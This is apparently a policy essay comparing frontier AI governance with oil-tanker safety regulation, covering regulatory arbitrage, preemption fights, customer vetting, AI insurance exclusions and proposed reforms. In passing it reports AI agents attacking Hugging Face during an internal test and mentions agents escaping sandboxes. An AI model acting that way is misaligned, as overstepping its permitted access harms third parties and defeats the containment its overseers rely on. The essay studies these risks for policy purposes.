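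Staff are harder to move than computers. The leading American developers employ thousands of people, many of them around San Francisco, and nearby rivals would gladly hire anyone who refused to leave. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but it was small, built its product on other companies' models and wanted foreign customers and investors. The move also did not free it from oversight by Chinese authorities, who investigated Meta's agreement to buy it.

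Model weights are the easiest asset to move, because a copy fits on a few hard drives. If a regulator finds a fault after a developer has published the weights, it can order the developer to stop offering the model, but nobody can retrieve the copies that others have already downloaded.

### Market access as port inspection

A developer cannot move its customers to another country, so a rule on sales in a large market works somewhat like port inspection. In an early example, Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The company restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check.

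Several companies have delayed or withheld products in the EU instead of changing them immediately. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but waited until July to launch it in the EU, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold new Llama models that could handle images from the EU because the rules were unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features there and blamed competition law. These companies did not relocate, but they gave up some European sales, often only temporarily. The disputes were mainly about privacy and competition, so they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a strict safety rule.

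Whether European rules protect people elsewhere depends on how easily a company can offer a separate version of its product in Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies apply EU standards worldwide because separate products would cost more. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that this would happen with parts of the AI Act. It is likely to happen with safety work done during training, because a developer usually trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere. It is less likely with a filter on the model's answers, which the developer can switch off for users outside Europe.

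The comparison with ports fails in two respects. Countries share no AI safety treaty that an inspector could apply, and most frontier laws let each developer write much of its own standard. A check at the point of sale can also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when no customer was involved. A model can therefore do damage where its owner never planned to do business, as the *Prestige* did.

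Research on regulatory competition in AI is mostly theoretical. Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, drawing on older fields such as privacy and competition law, argue that governments have to weigh regulatory arbitrage against the costs of fragmented rules. No published study appears to have measured whether strict AI rules make developers relocate. Studies of polluting industries generally find that environmental rules have only a small effect on where companies locate, because labour, transport and customers matter more. The same may be true of AI, where skilled staff and computing power are scarce.

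### Weaker rules without leaving

A shipowner who wants weaker rules can register ships in another country, but an AI developer that needs its local staff and customers has more reason to seek weaker rules where it is. There are many more examples of governments weakening AI rules than of developers moving to escape them.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. OpenAI opposed it and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, included neither the ban nor the audits. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on dangerous releases in 2025, with fines of up to $30 million. The final version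 dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

California depends on AI developers somewhat as flag states like Liberia depend on shipowners. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. That gives officials a reason to be lenient. But a developer's mistakes harm California more directly than a shipowner's mistakes harm a distant flag state, and California has sued OpenAI despite depending on the industry.

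The White House has pressured states with much less to lose. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February, the administration told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

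xAI and the Justice Department sued over a 2024 Colorado law on AI systems that make important decisions about people. The state replaced it with a narrower law before any court ruled. The suits probably contributed, but Governor Jared Polis had already expressed reservations when he signed the original.

The broader campaign is for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department's newer AI task force has taken over this work and will also coordinate investigations of crimes that involve AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.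 In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that treats conflicting state laws as invalid. The agency is now investigating the companies that some of those laws would regulate.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though it can discourage a state from passing one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws has produced no statute.

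Federal preemption would weaken the rules on developers only if the federal duties were weaker than the state laws they replaced. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June proposal that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states from regulating model development for three years.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues for a consistent national standard. He said conflicting requirements are particularly expensive for small businesses and might drive some services out of strict states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point about small businesses has little bearing on frontier AI laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to file different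 reports in three states.

Developers disagree about what regulation they want. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour one national framework and light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. A developer that persuades Congress to adopt its preferred rules can bind its rivals too, whereas shipowners who prefer strict rules cannot stop others from registering ships in countries with lax ones.

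The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain products, partly because technical standards were not ready. The delay helps companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring tools more than it helps frontier developers, whose separate duties stayed in force. But since 2 December, the EU has banned AI systems that create non-consensual sexual images, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

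In the United States, the campaign for weaker rules suffered a setback in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, now proposes that it override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author has not accepted the changes. Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a federal minimum would require either Trump's consent or a substantial number of Republican votes.

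## Whether business customers and insurers push for reliability

Customers and insurers can demand precautions that no law requires, and they can refuse to deal with careless companies. In shipping, customers became stricter over time, but Perrow thought insurers had become laxer.

Oil companies hire many of the tankers that carry their oil, and they inspect a ship before they hire it. Shaw, in *What's Behind Human Error?*, explains that this practice, called vetting, began because the companies feared being held responsible for a spill from a ship they had hired. Their inspectors check that a ship complies with the treaties and follows good practice for preventing fire, explosion and pollution. The companies share their reports, and other charterers came to require approval from several major oil companies. An owner who failed inspections could therefore lose much of the market.

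Shaw, a marine engineer, has little doubt that port inspections and vetting together cut oil pollution substantially. Double hulls spread in the same years, so vetting can't account for the whole reduction. Vetting also covers only the ships that these customers use. Owners have learned to prepare a ship for the inspector, and Shaw says it is sometimes unclear whether they are running a safe operation or gaming the inspection system.

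Vetting can also create legal risk for the buyer. Total had vetted and chartered the tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in 1999. In 2008 a French court convicted the company because it had vetted the ship carelessly. Shaw reports that after the trial, oil companies stopped telling owners that their ships were acceptable, although other charterers' contracts still required such approvals.

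In his 1999 afterword to *Normal Accidents*, Perrow wrote that insurers had historically insisted on safe practices to reduce their losses, which also benefited workers and communities. But reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had begun to collect premiums in dozens of currencies. They earned so much from trading on the differences between those currencies that it was profitable to insure more property just to obtain the premiums. Perrow also thought marine insurance could make owners complacent, since replacing a lost ship may cost less than upgrading it. He cited a survey showing that large losses in the oil and chemical industries were rising, but the increase does not show that currency trading was the cause.

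Oil companies pressed for safety because they expected to share the blame for a spill. According to Perrow, reinsurers stopped pressing for it because accidents no longer determined whether they made money.

### What business buyers ask for

Business customers have clearly affected how AI companies treat their data. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training its models on data that customers sent through its API, unless those customers agreed. Two months later, Samsung banned its staff from using chatbots after engineers had pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. That August, OpenAI launched a business version of ChatGPT and promised not to train on its customers' conversations.

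Buyers also worried about copyright. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all offered business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them if someone claims that a model's output infringes copyright. A customer that builds a product on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud loses this protection unless it uses certain filters and tests the product. Microsoft and the customer therefore both have a reason to prevent infringing output.

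Standard contracts give customers much less protection against other errors. Developers typically refuse to guarantee that a model's answers are accurate, and they cap their liability to a customer at about a year's fees. A bank that paid $2 million a year for a model and lost $50 million because of the model's mistakes could recover only about $2 million. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but their contracts are usually private.

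Uptime, the share of the time that a service is working, is easier to put in a contract than accuracy. Microsoft promises 99.9 percent uptime for OpenAI's models on its cloud, which allows almost nine hours of failure a year, and gives customers credit if it falls short. But uptime measures only whether the model responds, so a response that cites an invented court case still counts toward the target.

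Corporate security teams ask for independent audit reports as well, though these mostly cover how a supplier protects data and controls access to its systems. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to secure the right to inspect and audit suppliers in contracts for technology that supports a critical function. Several banks can share one audit, much as oil companies share inspection reports. The law is meant to keep banks running, so auditors are more likely to look at outages and security than at how a model affects rejected borrowers.

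A bank also has less bargaining power than an oil company. Shaw says there are over 1,000 tanker companies, so an oil company that rejects one can easily charter a ship from another. A bank that wants a frontier model has only a few suppliers, and it may buy the model through a cloud company that did not train it.

### Whether failures cost a developer customers

Fear of failure seems to slow buyers down. TechInformed's *aon flags ai governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the main barrier. But in McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88 percent said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, although most of these were still largely running pilots. Such concerns may have limited how far organisations used AI, but they did not keep many organisations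 from buying it.

Worried buyers do not necessarily change suppliers. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025. Only 11 percent had switched developers in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same developer. The sample is small, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Buyers who switched mostly wanted better performance. Performance includes some kinds of reliability, such as whether a coding model breaks a program, but not the harm a model might do to people other than the buyer.

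Customer pressure worked well in August and September 2025, when programmers complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the model, corrected them and published an explanation. The programmers could see the problem when they used Claude for their own work, and they could quickly try a rival's product.

The Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI's customers no such signal, because it happened during an internal test and did not make ChatGPT any worse at their work. A business might still have left because it disapproved or feared that an OpenAI agent would do the same on its own network. The McKinsey and Menlo surveys do not show whether any did.

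### Reliability for the buyer, safety for everyone else

Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets do more to prevent accidents that harm a product's buyers than accidents that harm outsiders. Buyers will pay less for a product that might hurt them, but they have no such reason to pay less for one that might hurt somebody else unless they expect to bear part of the cost.

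Business customers sometimes have the same interests as the other people their AI systems affect. If an agent deletes a customer's database, a fix protects the customer and anyone whose records were in it. In hiring, these interests can diverge, because an employer that is happy with its new staff has no reason to complain about the good applicants a model wrongly rejected.

Some buyers want models with fewer safeguards for outsiders. A security company that tests its clients' networks benefits from a model that never refuses to write an attack, but the public is safer if the model refuses such requests from strangers. When OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities, it withheld abilities these customers would have paid for.

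A business that buys AI has more reason to care about harm to outsiders when it has to compensate them. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a Canadian tribunal's order that Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. The airline was responsible for the information on its website, whoever had built the chatbot. This liability, like the liability oil companies feared from spills, gives the airline a reason to test its next chatbot more carefully. But the passenger could prove what the chatbot had said, whereas a rejected job applicant rarely has such proof, so the employer has less reason to press the developer for reliability.

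### Silent cover and new exclusions

Insurers could in principle make companies care about harm to outsiders by charging careless companies more. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a virtuous circle in which companies adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, those practices become standard, and more businesses become willing to use the technology.

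Most insurance policies do not mention AI, though, so an insurer may have to pay for an AI-related loss it never considered when writing the policy. Insurers call this silent cover. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in *Hindustan Times*, reports an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that over 90 percent of the AI risks that insurance covers are silent. An insurer that does not know it is covering a risk cannot charge for it or ask the customer to reduce it.

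After the NotPetya malware of 2017 caused losses under policies that did not mention hacking, the Lloyd's of London market required insurers to state explicitly whether their policies covered losses from cyberattacks. Insurers have begun to do the same with AI, mainly by excluding it. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional AI exclusions in January 2026. The table also includes a broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley.

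| Exclusion | Type of insurance | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage from generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, professional errors, fiduciary liability | Use or development of AI, including failure to recognise content from another party's AI |

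"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some breaches of privacy, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The families suing over chatbot users' deaths allege bodily injury, so a company with the first exclusion might have to pay such a claim itself. A break-in by an AI agent would more often fall under cyber or technology policies, which Verisk's three forms do not affect. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

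The existence of an exclusion does not show that insurers apply it. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusion forms, says he doesn't know how many insurers are adopting them. AIG can use them, but said in October that it takes on all of Verisk's standard forms automatically. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Erin Kenneally claims that many companies have already lost cover for AI. Her own company plans to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she benefits if people believe there is a problem.

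Exclusions may also be hard to enforce. Daniel Roth of the insurer Axa XL points out in Fakti.bg's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence* that investigators may never find out whether the attackers in a break-in used AI. The same uncertainty keeps insurers from learning which uses of AI cause claims.

An exclusion can improve safety by reducing moral hazard, the tendency of a company to be less careful when someone else will pay for its accidents. A business that loses its cover has to bear the loss itself, so it may test a model more thoroughly or demand better terms from the developer. But it also loses an outsider who might have inspected its precautions. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Silent cover fails this condition almost by definition, since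 it protects the company without anyone having examined its use of AI.

### A thousand policies and one model

Insurers have a better reason for refusing AI risks than their novelty. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. On average it will pay out $10 million a year (1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million). If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies from year to year, is

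√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million

An insurer with $20 million available could then pay every claim in more than 99.8 percent of years.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and a fault in it affects either all of them or none. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but there is a 1 percent chance that the insurer has to pay $1 billion. If it charged each customer $12,000, it would collect $12 million a year and need more than 83 years of premiums to cover that loss. Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results steadier, but here it would only increase the loss in a bad year.

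Real customers fall somewhere in between, because they use a model for different tasks and with different safeguards. If every pair of policies has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is √(1 + 999ρ) times as large as in the independent case. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it from $3.1 million to about $10.4 million.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found most of the other difficulties familiar. For instance, insurers have long refused to cover deliberate wrongdoing, including lying to investors about AI. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has made a similar point, saying that insurers could absorb one very large loss but not a developer's mistake that hits many of their customers at once.

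Insurers usually deal with losses too large for them by passing some of the risk to reinsurers. The 1988 explosion on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha, which killed 167 men, showed how this can go wrong. StrategicRISK's *Those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it* recounts that underwriters in London, some of whom were not marine specialists, had passed much of the risk from one firm to the next because reinsurance was cheap. The disaster nearly brought down London's marine insurance market. An underwriter who plans to pass on most of a risk has little reason to ask how well a platform's crew maintain its pumps, or how an AI company contains its agents.

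### Cover for the developers

Some insurers price AI risk. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for models that perform worse than promised. Leung and colleagues found that newer products specialise in risks such as invented answers, copyright claims and fraud using faked voices or video. They classified insurers' public statements, including marketing material, so their findings show what insurers claim to cover, not what they would pay.

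These policies sometimes come with tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that employs Trout and has backing from the Lloyd's market, wrote its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which calls for outside testing. The company links its insurance to the results. Insurers often base such policies on simulations of how frequently a model makes mistakes. The insurer is in effect auditing the model, and it will lose money if the audit is wrong. This gives it a stronger reason to be accurate than most outside evaluators have, since developers pay them regardless of what happens later. But simulations measure frequent errors much better than rare disasters.

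The amounts insured are also small compared with the possible losses. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. AIUC has described a hypothetical scenario in which a severe AI accident causes about $100 billion in direct losses. OpenAI's reported cover would pay for at most 0.3 percent of that.

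George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would like to buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Lewin-Smith sells insurance and may gain from talk of a shortage. However, Kalinich, whose firm OpenAI has used as its broker, also said the industry doesn't have enough capacity for model providers.

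Developers have therefore considered insuring themselves. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using some of its own money for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. OpenAI has discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can set money aside for claims, but its owner doesn't have to satisfy an independent insurer.

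Insurers price small, well-defined failures, refuse to cover most of the developers' largest risks, and have so far ignored much of the AI risk in ordinary businesses' policies. Customers already press for reliability on the kinds of failures that insurers price. Insurers' scrutiny would add most for risks to outsiders, but they largely won't cover those risks.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies cover much of the risk and explicit AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, found that over 90 percent of the businesses it surveyed wanted cover for AI risks and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Interest was highest among heavy users of AI and firms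 that had already had serious incidents. The customers most likely to claim may therefore be the keenest to buy, which would make the insurance expensive for everyone else.

Growth would not necessarily make insurers strict. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excluded AI. This may keep cover available, but it favours insurers that ask fewer questions. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, and have encouraged them to comply only on paper or hide information. Insurers can also withdraw cover after a disaster. After the September 11 attacks cost them more than $40 billion, they restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the losses.

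David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers could help enforce the White House Accord. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer might in some circumstances deny directors' and officers' cover, which protects executives from paying claims personally. This would give executives a strong reason to act on written warnings, but also a reason to prefer that staff not write them.

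## Reforms that could change the classification

Shipping has already tried several of the reforms that people now propose for AI. Its record gives some idea of whether an error-inducing industry can change and which reforms are effective.

### What changed on tankers

Oil tanker safety got worse before it improved. Oil companies once carried most of their oil in ships they owned or had hired for long periods. After the oil-price shocks of the 1970s, Shaw explains, they increasingly hired tankers by the voyage, and careful owners got the same rates as careless ones. Those rates were low, so owners cut crews and neglected maintenance. Many companies that kept the older, costlier standards went out of business.

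Two reforms followed the accidents of the 1980s and early 1990s. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the United States required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a rock could pierce the outer hull without reaching the oil, and other countries followed. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which became compulsory for tankers in 1998 and for most other large ships in 2002. Shaw writes that the code requires companies to write operating and maintenance procedures, pay for safe management, submit to audits and name someone ashore who will act on crews' concerns. Each company designs its own safety system, much as California's SB 53 lets AI developers write their own safety frameworks.

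Tanker incidents fell sharply between 1990 and about 2003. Shaw thinks the rate then rose slightly, even allowing for a larger fleet. Large spills kept falling, from about eight a year in the 1990s to about two in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, which tanker owners fund to help clean up spills. Double hulls may explain the difference, since they keep oil in the ship after a collision but don't prevent collisions.

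It is harder to say whether written procedures or outside pressure caused the earlier fall. The ISM Code cannot have started it, because the code bound tankers only from 1998. Shaw credits procedures, which tanker companies had begun to write in the 1980s, but he adds that port inspectors and charterers made the owners follow them. Charterers' inspectors found crews smoking and welding where they shouldn't and navigating by uncorrected charts. Owners quickly stopped this once they could lose customers over it. The industry had known for years that these practices were wrong, so the change probably came from enforcement.

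Evidence from other ships supports the same conclusion. The ISM Code covers them too, but the world fleet's rate of serious accidents showed no downward trend from 1994 to 2011. Oltedal and Engen (2011) noted that accidents involving human error seemed to be rising although the code was fully in force. Most of these ships had port inspections but no customers as demanding as the oil companies. The comparison is rough because the statistics count different kinds of accident, but it suggests that procedures achieve little unless somebody with power over the owner checks them.

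An industry can change category, at least in part. The tanker trade became much better at avoiding error, but this took more than thirty years after the *Torrey Canyon* spill, and several more disasters.

### Seven proposals for AI

| Reform | Criterion it would change | Nearest precedent | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accident investigator | Feedback from incidents | US National Transportation Safety Board | Two bills in Congress |
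| Confidential near-miss reporting | Reporting culture | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Part of one bill |
| Embedded evaluators | Ownership, since executives could no longer overrule a warning in private | Resident bank examiners | At work in Anthropic; OpenAI has pledged to match it |
| Safety cases before training runs | Competitive pressure, since caution would no longer need proof of danger | British offshore oil | Voluntary |
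| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Who bears the harm | Oil-spill treaties | Academic proposals |
| Licences | Regulatory strength | Aircraft certification | One main bill in Congress |
| Agreed limits on pace | Competitive pressure | The 1974 pause in genetic engineering | Proposals by Anthropic's chief executive and others |

### Investigators and near misses

AI companies largely investigate their own incidents, as SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* points out. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, proposed an independent five-member board. The president would appoint its members and the Senate would confirm them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, but it could not regulate anyone. A rival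 bipartisan bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, followed on 18 November. It would put the board inside CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, and bar it from assigning liability, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports.

The choice between the two matters because the United States has already tried a board without much independence. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, had no subpoena power. In 2024 it still wrote a frank report blaming Microsoft's security culture for a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another Chinese campaign.

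Barkett and colleagues recommend the National Transportation Safety Board as a model because it is independent of the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. But the board cannot make anyone act on them. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that in July 2026 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing safety measures. The ship collisions Tasca studied are a further warning, because the board's marine reports left out the owners' faults.

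An AI investigator would also depend on logs, but each developer decides which of its agents' logs to keep, and a subpoena can't recover any that have been deleted.

Markey's bill would add a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The system would cover cyber events that could have disrupted critical systems or exposed sensitive information, so it would probably exclude a case where a model nearly gave someone fatal medical advice. Anonymity would be hard to preserve because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed report could identify the company and perhaps the team.

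Shipping adopted near-miss reporting on the theory that small accidents and large ones share causes, but the theory has limits. Shaw cites the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, where preventing personal injuries had not dealt with the hazards of the process itself. Developers might likewise learn little about agents that escape their sandboxes from a system filled mostly with reports of invented references. Shaw also warns that crews whose bonuses depend on low injury counts may stop reporting injuries.

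### Evaluators inside the companies

The reform that has advanced furthest needed no legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages on its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights this admission. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

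Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six people from METR received company computers, desks and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly if it thinks a redaction is unjustified. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

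Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The arrangement is weakest on independence, because Anthropic chose the evaluator and can presumably end it. Reuters had also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI first sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but thinks the access falls short of what the companies promised.

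Another complaint, from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, is that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Bank supervision is also a less reassuring precedent than Amodei implies. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses there but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough, even though they could give it orders. METR can only publish, which may be enough to embarrass a company but not to stop a training run that is about to start.

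### Safety cases

With a safety case, the people who want to go ahead have to show that doing so is safe. Barkett and colleagues warn against a form of staged release that reverses this burden, so that, as with the *Challenger*, the next stage begins unless somebody shows a failure. They want each new generation of models to need its own evidence of safety, and they want someone independent of the people releasing a model to have the authority to halt the release.

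In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed preparing safety cases before training runs. This is difficult because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer can argue more convincingly about the safeguards around it, for example that an agent in training cannot reach the internet and that somebody will stop the run if it does. OpenAI's September incident was a failure of such safeguards.

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster. A regulator must accept each one before the installation can operate. Serious oil and gas leaks later fell, though other changes contributed. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe.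 The value of a safety case depends on who has the power to reject it, because an AI developer with a successful product and a launch date could easily write a similarly flawed one.

### Liability and insurance

Under strict liability, victims would have to show that a model caused their loss but not that its developer was careless. Compulsory insurance would make sure there was money to pay them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a combination like this in 2024, along with punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

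In the earlier example of a $200 million precaution, the company bore 20 percent of the harm and needed to bear more than 40 percent for the measure to pay. Suppose half of the victims can still trace the harm, but strict liability lets 90 percent of those win their cases and insurance lets them recover their full losses. The company would then bear 45 percent of the harm (0.5 × 0.9 × 1) and adopt the measure, assuming its insurance premium depends on its own precautions. The reform would do nothing for the half of victims who cannot trace the harm.

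Amodei opposes strict liability. He argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them from such claims. He also thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety. Insurers are a bigger obstacle, because they have few records of losses to base prices on and won't sell as much cover as the largest developers want.

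Governments solved a similar problem after the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill by capping liability. A 1969 treaty made tanker owners strictly liable for oil pollution, up to a limit that depended on the size of the ship, and required them to carry insurance for that amount. Victims have been much more likely to receive some compensation since then, but owners have less to fear from a very large spill. The arrangement for American nuclear operators might also suit an industry with few companies. If an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers, the owners of all the others must contribute. This gives each owner a financial reason to care how the rest run their plants.

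### Licences

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft. Under his June 2026 proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its own plan the same month for a federal framework that builds on state laws.

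Blocking releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test. The FRONTIER Act could reach further, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if that work posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," and it would create a system of licensed assessors (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). If developers choose and pay the assessors, the assessors may end up like the classification societies that shipowners can switch.

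In September, President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for regulation, writing that strong rules would bankrupt the companies. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said Congress couldn't rush. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Those two requirements seem more likely to pass than a power to stop development.

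Aircraft certification helped make flying very safe, but a licence doesn't guarantee safety. The 737 MAX was certified before its two fatal crashes, and much of that certification relied on Boeing's own analysis.

### Agreed limits on pace

Every other reform leaves each developer afraid that a less careful rival will overtake it. Amodei therefore also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an understanding with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that includes speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over the design of their successors. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

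*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how a narrower agreement might work. A developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities. If the model fails, the developer pauses and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the capability and met agreed safety thresholds. The pauses could be voluntary, contractual, run by a common auditor, or required by law.

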